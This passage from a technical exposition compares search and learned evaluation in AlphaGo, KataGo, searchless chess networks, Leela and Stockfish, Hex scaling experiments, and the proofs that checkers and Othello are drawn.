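The next simulation goes to A. If the values stay equal, the visits remain roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. But if the search now finds a good continuation after B that raises B's average value to 0.1 above the others, B scores 0.3 and gets the next four simulations. By then its bonus has fallen enough for the search to choose A again. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the search depends increasingly on the values.

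The rule never excludes a move, but it can delay trying one for a long time. The search would not try a move with a probability of 0.001 until after about 1,000 simulations, even if it looked as good as the rest.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the original policy network, trained on human moves, than when it used the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. Ousherovitch and Tewari's later work on theorem proving also suggests that a policy guiding a search needs to give every plausible option a reasonable chance.

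A more accurate policy can also weaken the program if it is slow. The team tried a larger network that evaluated each position in all eight rotations and reflections and averaged the results. Without search, it beat the match version's policy network in 69% of games. In the full program, with the same thinking time, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, which made the search correspondingly smaller.

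### Narrowing and shortening the tree

The policy network narrows the tree by directing most simulations to a few moves at each node. The value function shortens it by estimating the result without playing to the end. Go needs both because a game offers about 250 moves per turn and lasts about 150 turns. If the policy network left five moves at each turn, it alone would reduce the search to 5¹⁵⁰ lines of play, or about 10¹⁰⁵. If the value function allowed the search to stop after ten turns, it alone would leave 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. Together they would leave 5¹⁰, which is fewer than ten million.

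Silver and colleagues measured what each component contributed by removing it and playing a tournament. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Every version had five seconds per move on the same kind of machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| No value network | 2416 |
| No rollouts | 2177 |
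| No policy network | 2077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1517 |
| Rollouts only, with search | 1457 |

Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, even though a simpler policy based on hand-written patterns replaced it. Having no policy at all would presumably lower the rating further. Removing the rollouts did more damage than removing the value network. These two methods made different kinds of error because the value network approximated the result of strong play, while a rollout exactly scored a finished game of weaker play.

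Search contributed more to AlphaGo's strength than any other single component. The policy network alone was rated 1,373 points below the complete program and about 400 below Crazy Stone, which searched but had no deep network. With two seconds per move, increasing the number of search threads from one to 40 raised AlphaGo's rating from 2203 to 2890, and most of the gain came from the first few doublings.

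In October 2015 a larger version of AlphaGo, running on many machines with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. During the match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match against Kasparov. The two games differ, and the number of positions doesn't measure total computation, because evaluating a position with AlphaGo's networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than using a traditional hand-written formula.

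### AlphaGo Zero and the self-play loop

A similar but stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The following year, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It used one network for both the policy and the value function, and no rollouts. The network started with random settings and improved by repeating a loop:

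1. The program plays games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who eventually won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's visits and its value comes closer to the actual result.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over in step 1.

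The quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. For each move, π is the share of visits it received in the search and p is the probability from the policy. The second term is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, with the search's preferences in place of human text.

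The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the policy that guides it. The policy might favour a move that loses a group of stones three turns later. The search finds the loss and shifts its visits elsewhere, and training then teaches the network to avoid the move without searching. The next search starts from this better policy and can find subtler mistakes. A network that never tried unlikely moves could keep overlooking good ones, so the program also mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search. The noise serves much the same purpose as the uniform policy that Orseau and colleagues mixed into Levin tree search.

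The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. At around 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, it ran roughly a trillion simulations. Ladders, which human beginners learn early, were among the last basic ideas it learned. After training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

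Silver and colleagues tested this larger version with and without search. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, running its full search on 176 graphics processors, was rated 3,144 in the same comparison. After training, the network alone, evaluated once per move, was therefore almost as strong as the earlier program with a large search. Search still added 2,130 points, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win.

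Training the policy to copy human moves was less effective than training it through self-play. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted human moves better than the self-taught one, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same loop to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. It dropped the 400-game test and kept updating a single network.

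### How far the branching factor fell

In 2016, Silver and colleagues measured how often AlphaGo's policy network predicted the human move, how well the program played with different components, and roughly how the number of positions it evaluated compared with Deep Blue's. None of these measurements gives an effective branching factor, so they don't establish the claim, common in popular explanations, that the network cut the branching factor from 250 to a handful. The 57% accuracy, for example, is how often the policy's first choice matched the human move, which doesn't tell us how many moves the search would need to consider to include the best one.

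AlphaGo kept an entry for every legal move at each expanded node of its search tree. AlphaGo Zero even kept moves that fill in a player's own secure territory, which all earlier programs had excluded. The search never visited most legal moves, but a large enough search would eventually have tried them.

The effective branching factor is also hard to define here. In a puzzle it depends on the depth of the solution, but a search for a good Go move has no solution at a known depth. A uniform tree of 1,600 nodes could be two moves deep with a branching factor of about 40, four moves deep with a factor of 6, or ten moves deep with a factor just under 2. Real search trees reach different depths along different lines. It is fair to say that the policy concentrated the search on a small fraction of the legal moves, but the "handful" is an illustration, not an experimental result.

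### KataGo and the value of more search

AlphaGo was never released, so most later measurements use KataGo, a free program that learns by a version of the AlphaZero loop. Volunteers have run its training on their own computers since 2020 and had contributed more than 106 million games by November 2026. In August 2026, KataGo's developers began switching its self-play to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

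KataGo's strength rises steadily with the number of visits, which is roughly the number of simulations per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates this strength on the rating scale used for human professionals. Without search, the best network of the time was rated about 2738, a weak professional's level. Eight simulations raised this to 3063, enough to place it among the world's top 500 players. Above 128 simulations it was superhuman, and at 512 its rating was about 4500, more than 600 points above the best human's. These ratings come from a chain of comparisons between programs, so they are less certain than ratings earned in games against people.

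Between 8 and 512 simulations the number doubles six times, so each doubling added about 240 points. Other estimates are similar. A model fitted in *modeling elo ratings for katago 18b and 28b networks* (chinchangyang, 2024) implies 181 to 187 points per doubling at up to a few hundred visits. KataGo's developers suggest 150 to 250 for a doubling in speed. If a doubling adds 200 points, a program that searches twice as long as a copy of itself wins about three games in four. Each further 200 points requires another doubling, so a thousandfold increase in search adds about 2,000 points.

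A better network also increases strength, though it usually takes longer to run. When chinchangyang compared two KataGo networks, the larger one matched the smaller one's strength with about a third fewer visits (332 instead of 512). But each visit took about 50% longer, so the search took just over five seconds with either network.

In other cases, learned judgement can replace a great deal of search. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested a weak and a strong network on endgame puzzles for which a separate program can calculate every winning move. On 22 difficult puzzles, the strong network found a winning move about 58% of the time with no search. The weak network needed searches of 102,400 visits to reach about 60%. The strong network took around 50 times as long per visit, so it did about as well with roughly 2,000 times less computation, not counting the computation used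 to train it.

More search did not make up for everything the strong network had failed to learn. With 100 visits, it solved 74% of the same puzzles. As Husna and Müller repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose at first and then fell. Some puzzles remained unsolved at every number of visits they tried.

Training the network in the 2022 ratings took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days, or about 43 years, on a single graphics processor of the time. This computation is done once and spread over every later game.

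Some of KataGo's reductions in search need no learning. If four exchanges in separate parts of the board can happen in any order, 24 sequences lead to the same position. An ordinary tree search treats these as 24 positions and searches below each one. Since 2022, KataGo has merged them and searched the position once. KataGo's *Releases* notes that the benefit varies a great deal, depending partly on the hardware.

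Opponents trained to exploit KataGo can beat it, but the best human players now need a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that Shin lost the first game badly and won the last by 11.5 points. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers gave Shin a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game Shin chose a long, standard opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to overcome the handicap.

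## Chess played without search

AlphaGo Zero's trained network played Go well with a single evaluation per move, although search made it far stronger. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind later ran a larger test of the same idea in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose moves without examining any continuation. A search program supplied the training data, so the experiment measures how much of a search's result a network can reproduce without searching.

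### Learning from an engine's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues started with 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website. The games contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, they ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, for 50 milliseconds. Stockfish searched the continuations and estimated the chance of winning as a percentage. The network learned to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

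In a game, the program chooses a move in four steps:

1. Give the network the current position and one legal move.
2. The network assigns a probability to each of 128 equal ranges of win percentage.
3. Average the ranges, weighted by their probabilities, to get one win percentage for the move.
4. Repeat for every legal move, and play the one with the highest result.

The network runs about 30 times per turn, but it never receives the position after a move, let alone the opponent's replies.

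The program reached a rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, which is in the range of grandmasters on the site. In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The program's rating was only 2299 when it played mostly against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish an occasional tactical mistake more reliably.

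The higher rating is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the label "grandmaster" because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested networks of this kind at slow time limits.

The program also had help from outside the network. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes switched aimlessly between ways of winning, because the training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. The program therefore consulted Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%. A hand-written check also helped it avoid draws by repetition, which the network could not detect from a single position.

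### How much strength search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their network, Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. They also tested each program on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found every move of the solution. In the table, "value only" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best evaluation, which amounts to a search one move deep.

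| Program | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 5 ms |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, policy only | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 ms |
| Leela, value only | 2418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Searchless network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
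| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% | 1,501 ms |

A search of 400 simulations added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy and 693 to AlphaZero's. Without search, Leela would score about 4% against the version with search, and AlphaZero about 2%. The searchless network was about as strong as Leela's policy and 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

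How a program divides its effort also matters. The two versions of Stockfish used about the same time per position, but one had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, however bad. The other could spend more of its time on promising moves, and was 224 points stronger. Leela with 400 simulations was 440 points stronger than Leela's value function applied to each move, and took no longer. The value function took as long as it did partly because the test evaluated the moves one at a time.

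Puzzle scores can be a poor guide to playing strength. On puzzles, the searchless network came within a fraction of a percentage point of AlphaZero with search, but AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in the tournament. Miłosz and colleagues took a strong Leela network and trained it further on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored about 20% of the points in games against the original. They attribute the fall to training on a fixed set of positions that differed from those the network reached in its own games.

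### Search moved into training

The searchless network is a large-scale case of amortised search. Its 15.3 billion training evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of Stockfish running continuously on one machine. The network then chose moves about 25 times faster than the version of Stockfish it had learned from. At that rate, it would have to play more than 500 million moves, or about 13 million games, before the time saved matched the time spent on the evaluations. Training the network on 128 specialised chips took additional computing time.

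Even then, avoiding search is worthwhile only if no faster program plays as well. Leela with 400 simulations took twice as long per move as the searchless network but was 559 points stronger. Ruoss and colleagues did not aim to build a competitive engine, and said theirs would do poorly in computer tournaments that limit computation.

How much a network learns from a search depends partly on how much of the search's result is kept in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks on data from the same games, one to predict the value of every legal move and the other to predict only the move Stockfish preferred. The first was 492 points stronger. It had about 30 times as many training examples, but it was still 252 points stronger when both were trained on the same number.

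A better network design can make the same approach work with much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played against itself with a search of 600 positions per move. Its policy alone reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network on the same scale, and used 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move instead of 427 billion. The network reached 2466 when it evaluated the position after every legal move.

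Much of the improvement came from representing the board in a way that suits chess. The DeepMind network received the position as a line of text and had to learn how places in that line relate to one another. Opposite corners of the board are far apart in the line, although a bishop can cross between them in one move. Chessformer treats each square as a separate item and adjusts the connections between squares according to the position, so it can link squares that are a rook's or a bishop's move apart.

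Training a network to copy a search may not be the best way to prepare it to play without one. The search that produced Leela's games could work with a policy that spread its probability over several moves, because the search would examine them. Miłosz and colleagues therefore took a network trained this way and trained it further through self-play without search, rewarding good results. The gain was at most 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and they warn that choosing the best of many training runs probably inflates it.

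### Memorisation and the remaining gap

The network cannot have stored the answers. It had about one parameter for every two positions in the training data, and chess games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. In a test set of games from a different month, 14.7% of the positions also appeared in the training data, mostly from openings. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared there, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

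The network's skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar kinds of position. The 9-million-parameter version was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but only 1539 at Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. Ruoss and colleagues did not report the same test for the largest network.

The researchers could not say whether more scale would close the gap to Stockfish. Larger networks and more games improved the results, and the largest network showed no sign of overfitting. But when they made a small network deeper while keeping the number of parameters fixed, its puzzle score levelled off at around 16 layers. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move in the training data did not improve a small network's puzzle score, which suggests that the quality of the evaluations was not the limiting factor.

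Expert players who reviewed the network's losses to other programs found that most came from a single tactical blunder, which the opponent then refuted. A search would often expose such a blunder by trying the opponent's replies. The network has only its evaluation to rely on, and one mistake in a long game can undo the benefit of many good moves.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network can work out future moves internally even when the program using it does no search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's policy network. The network has a separate set of activations (internal values) for each of the 64 squares and updates them over 15 layers.

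In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should matter, even though neither of the first two moves involves that square. The researchers tested this as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct first move.
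2. Run it on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece, where the best move is different.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the third move's square had an average effect large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the altered square, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect. The researchers also found a part of the network that often passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's. A simple model they trained to predict the third move from the activations was right 92% of the time.

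These results apply to a selected group of positions. Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, because look-ahead seemed most likely there. They followed only the best line in each puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network compares several lines, as a search does. Cruz (2025) found evidence in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies greatly with the position.

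In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a larger Leela network. They broke its computation down into thousands of simple features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square", and identified those that mattered most for each of its two highest-rated moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features. This suggests that the network assesses candidate moves in parallel, through mostly separate calculations, whereas a search program usually follows lines one after another.

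They also measured how often BT4 solved forced-checkmate puzzles without search. Miłosz and colleagues later retested the network, limiting the last group to mates in exactly five moves.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Miłosz and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

These labels count only the attacker's moves, so a mate in five is nine moves deep including the defender's replies. At 35 options per move, a full tree of that depth has about 8 × 10¹³ leaves. BT4 solved more than half of these puzzles with one evaluation for each of the attacker's moves.

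The network evaluates the position afresh at every turn, so after a correct first move a mate in five becomes a mate in four. Dividing each success rate by the rate for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds the first move. By this estimate, using the second set of figures, it misses the first move about 1% of the time in a mate in two, 6% in a mate in three, 17% in a mate in four and 25% in a mate in five. Accuracy falls steadily as depth increases, without a sharp limit. Forced mates are a favourable test because they consist largely of checks and often follow familiar patterns.

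Some failures have little to do with depth. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate in one move. BT4 gave the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, so without search it would play the capture. When they removed a white pawn that had no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many cases like this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move to see how the choice changed through the network. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was still working, but the last layers shifted the choice towards safer, quieter moves. When the researchers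 adjusted the activations to counteract this shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

A small amount of search would correct many of these errors. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value function rated the position after the correct move above the one after the policy's move, so a program that compared the two would have switched to the correct move. Miłosz and colleagues found that when BT4 chose the wrong move in a puzzle, the right one was its second choice 71% of the time. AlphaGo's search rule tries a strong second choice within the first few simulations, so this kind of error usually does little harm to a program that searches.

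The evidence suggests that these networks look ahead to some extent, but nobody has shown that they carry out anything like a full tree search. Each network has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every position, while a search program can spend longer on a difficult one.

### A small network in a large search

Stockfish relies much less on learning and much more on search than Leela does. Its network is small and only evaluates positions, while its search covers an enormous number of them. The network is also designed for speed. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again.

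Stockfish's search builds on alpha–beta pruning. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now considering another. If one of Black's replies to the second move wins for Black, White can reject that move without examining the other replies. This never changes the result of the search, unlike discarding moves because a policy gives them a low probability. The reduction depends on trying good moves early, and there is none if the program always tries the worst move first. With 35 options per move, a tree eight moves deep has about 2.3 trillion leaves. A program that always tries the best move first examines only about three million of them, which reduces the effective branching factor from 35 to about 6. Stockfish also cuts short the search of moves that look unpromising, which reduces the search further but can miss a good move.

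In matches that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and its opponent, Stockfish, about 60 million. Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation then, and both programs ran on powerful machines. On the single chip in the 2024 experiment, Leela completed 400 simulations in 116 milliseconds, or about 3,400 per second.

A slow network can be worth using if each evaluation makes the search much more selective. In that experiment, Leela with 400 simulations came within 77 points of Stockfish while using less than a tenth of the time. But the chip was built for neural networks, which favours Leela, and no single piece of hardware gives both designs a fair test.

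Improving Leela's network makes the full program stronger, but by less than it improves play without search. Without search, Chessformer's policy was 278 points stronger than the network of similar size that Leela had previously used in tournaments. With search, Monroe and colleagues measured gains of a little over 100 points at each of three time limits. The search could already find some of what the better network had learned. Unlike the larger network that AlphaGo's developers tried, Chessformer also needed less computation per evaluation, so Leela did not have to search fewer positions.

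In some positions, a better evaluation helps more than any practical amount of search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position as clearly winning, and it continued to do so for more than 100 moves. The game ended in a draw. One of Monroe and Chalmers's networks gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% in a single evaluation. Search helps little against a fortress because the stronger side can keep making harmless moves, and no line of reasonable length shows that it cannot make progress. Monroe and Chalmers develop Leela's networks and chose the example to illustrate the networks' strengths.

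Stockfish led the main computer chess competitions in early 2026. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which ran from January to April, by 59 points to 41. Its opponent, Reckless, also combines a fast evaluation network with a deep search. Leela failed to reach the final for the first time in several seasons. In January, Stockfish beat Leela in the final of the championship's cup event, with seven wins, three losses and 12 draws.

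The gap between the two designs is fairly small. Leela lost all six season finals before 2026 but scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each. Its earlier wins in the championship's events include a cup, where it beat Stockfish in the final, and two tournaments with around 40 programs each. It also scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 Premier Division, but Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, discounts this result because the two programs played so few games there.

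## Hex, checkers and Othello: larger boards and proofs of perfect play

The Go and chess experiments kept the board the same size and varied the network or the amount of search, so they don't show how fast the computation needed for good play grows as the game gets larger. Hex is convenient for measuring this because its rules work on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws.

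### Perfect play on larger boards

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's self-play loop to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies of each network during training and played them against one another to work out their Elo ratings. All the networks used a search of 64 positions per move.

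Elo ratings only compare players with each other, so the scale needed a fixed point. MoHex, an established Hex program, can play perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and Jones set its rating to zero. The best networks won about half their games against it, which is the expected result when two perfect players take turns going first.

The training compute needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each row added to the board, or about 120,000-fold from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the 9 × 9 board, the fastest training run took just under three hours on one graphics card.

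The number of ways to fill the board rises far faster. Each cell can be empty, black or white, so a board of side n has 3 to the power n² colourings. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells and multiplies the count by 3¹⁷, or about 10⁸. From 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the count grows by a factor of about 10³⁴. This comparison is crude because many colourings could never occur in a game, and even a search without a network would skip most of the rest. Still, the exponent for the trained networks was far smaller, and it grew with the side of the board instead of its area. The compute required remained exponential over the whole range Jones tested.

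If the same rate continued to 19 × 19, one of the standard sizes, perfect play would take about 280 million times as much training as on 9 × 9, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. Nobody can check this, because no program plays perfectly on a board that large. Within the range tested, Jones could predict results for larger boards from those for smaller ones. But *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that the curves relating a network's performance to its scale often bend, so a trend fitted to seven small boards may not continue.

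Strong play takes much less computation than perfect play, and programs passed the human level on large Hex boards in 2020. Specialised training matters a great deal on these boards. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on a 13 × 13 board, four general-purpose strategies, two of which used search, scored 0% against KataHex, a program with a deep network trained for Hex.

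Playing strength rose smoothly with training. Jones saw no sudden jump that might have meant a network had discovered a rule like the one about multiples of three in the counter game. A player with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two games in three. Jones points out that a player who draws twice as many random numbers as its opponent has the same chance of drawing the highest. Perhaps a Hex network has a pool of strategies that grows with training, and the player with the best strategy wins. Jones says the similarity in odds may be a coincidence.

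### Exchanging training for search

Jones also varied the size of the search on the 9 × 9 board, from 1 to 512 positions per move. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the compute during play. This trade-off ends when the search is down to one position per move.

Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much the player will play. Increasing training compute tenfold adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the compute used on moves. Total compute therefore falls only if the original player would have used more than about ten times its training compute on play. A second tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the first, and only a fifteenth of the original playing compute is left to reduce. It lowers the total only if the original player would have used more than about 1,450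 times its training compute on play.

Jones had expected training to take much more compute than search for the same gain in strength, because training has to improve the choice of move across all the positions that might come up, while search has to improve it only in the current one.

The exchange rate between training and search comes from a single game with simple rules, played on small boards, and Jones warned that the smooth trends might be peculiar to Hex. Husna and Müller showed with Go puzzles that search and training are not always interchangeable.

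### The minimal tree

Winning half its games against a perfect player is good evidence that a network plays perfectly, but it is not proof, because a proof has to cover the network's reply to every possible move. A formula gives the minimum work that alpha–beta pruning, the method behind Stockfish's search, must do.

Suppose a game is a draw with best play. A proof needs a strategy for White that never does worse than a draw, and another for Black. White's strategy contains one move at each of White's turns and every legal reply at each of Black's. In a uniform tree with b moves per position and an even depth d, each player moves d/2 times, so the strategy ends in b to the power d/2 leaves. Black's strategy has the same number. The two have one leaf in common, the end of the game in which both players follow their strategies, so the total is

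2 × b^(d/2) − 1

This is the minimal tree. With three moves per position and a depth of four, it has 17 of the full tree's 81 leaves. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the formula for the number of leaves to Michael Levin in 1961. Levin tree search is named after Leonid Levin.

Alpha–beta pruning examines exactly these leaves if it always tries the best move first. Lecture slides by Sturtevant (2013) also give a figure for average ordering, b to the power 3d/4. For a tree about the size of chess, with 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, the numbers are:

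| Order in which moves are tried | Leaves examined |
|---|---|
| Worst first | 3 × 10¹²³ |
| Average | 4 × 10⁹² |
| Best first | 10⁶² |

Perfect judgement halves the exponent in the number of leaves, which removes more than 10⁶¹ leaves for every one it keeps. Even so, a computer that checked a billion billion leaves per second would need about 4 × 10³⁶ years to check those that remain.

Programs came close to this limit long before deep learning. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) examined tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello at positions where one good move was enough to end the search of that position. The first move tried was good enough more than 90% of the time in most of the tree, though in Othello this fell to about 75% near the leaves. Chess programs of the period searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum, so even a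 perfect policy could have saved little more than half the work in a fixed-depth search.

That minimum doesn't account for differences between sufficient moves, some of which lead to much smaller proofs than others. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few legal replies, while a quiet move that also wins may leave dozens. Plaat and colleagues found that choosing the move that needs less search could make the tree significantly smaller. A prover can therefore benefit from estimating how large each proof will be, as well as who is winning.

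### Checkers and Othello

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that it is a draw after a project that began in 1989, with a break of about five years. They worked from both ends of the game:

1. Working backwards from finished games, a program calculated the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. This endgame database holds 39 trillion positions.
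2. A second program, the manager, built the proof from the starting position and chose which positions needed work.
3. Solvers searched each of these positions until they reached the database or ran out of time. They first used Chinook, a program that was already stronger than any human player, and then a method designed for proofs.
4. If the solvers could not settle a position, they returned Chinook's estimate of who was ahead, and the manager used it to decide what to try next.

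The manager began by treating any position with a large enough advantage as won. Once it had a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and filled in the positions that no longer qualified, repeating this until only exact results counted. The team also gave it a line of play from the human literature so that it would start in a relevant part of the tree.

The solvers examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, while the team roughly estimated that perfect alpha–beta pruning alone would have needed about 10²¹. After the team removed everything the proof did not need, 3.3 million of the 15.1 million positions that the manager had sent to the solvers remained. Wrong guesses about where to look had therefore multiplied the work at this level of the search by less than five.

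Othello is much larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that it too is a draw. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares empty, treating mirror images and rotations as the same, and had the Othello program Edax evaluate each for ten seconds. An algorithm then used these estimates to choose 2,587 positions whose predicted results would together prove the draw if they were correct, and all of them were.

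Verifying the estimates took far more work than making them. It required exact results for 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about a billion positions to get each result. If a result contradicted the estimate, the algorithm chose further positions to solve.

The table compares the work in the two proofs with the size of the games. The figure for Othello's minimal tree is based on Takizawa's averages of 10 moves per position and 58 moves per game.

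| Game | Possible positions | Leaves in the minimal tree | Positions searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10¹⁴, plus 4 × 10¹³ in the database |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

In both games the minimal tree has more leaves than there are positions, because the same position appears again each time a different order of moves leads to it. Merging repeated positions, as KataGo does, avoids this duplication. The searches also covered far fewer positions than the games contain, since a strategy needs only one move at each of the player's own turns and most positions never arise.

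Much of the computation for Othello went into positions that Edax had estimated to be clearly won or lost. A player could safely ignore most of these, but the proof had to cover them. Some took Edax a long time, and Takizawa suspects that its evaluation is far off in positions unlikely to occur in real games.

### Networks that estimate the length of a proof

Self-play networks have the same weakness, because they train mostly on games between strong players, while a proof has to refute every bad move the losing side could make. In *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) tried to correct this by retraining a network during the proof. They tested the method on 7 × 7 killall-Go, in which Black starts with two stones and has to capture every white stone, while White wins by keeping one group alive.

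They also changed what the network predicts. AlphaZero's value function may rate two winning moves equally even if one needs a thousand times as much search to prove. Wu and colleagues used a proof cost network, which estimates the logarithm of the number of positions the solver will have to examine. The solver works as follows:

1. A manager searches from the opening and uses the network to estimate the cost of proving each position it reaches.
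2. When the estimate is low enough, it sends the position to a worker program, which tries to complete the proof.
3. The manager adds any result to its tree. If the worker fails, the manager searches further from that position.
4. Meanwhile, a trainer plays new games from the positions the manager is working on and updates the network about every two minutes.

The network may forget what it learned about earlier parts of the proof, but this does no harm because the manager has already stored those results.

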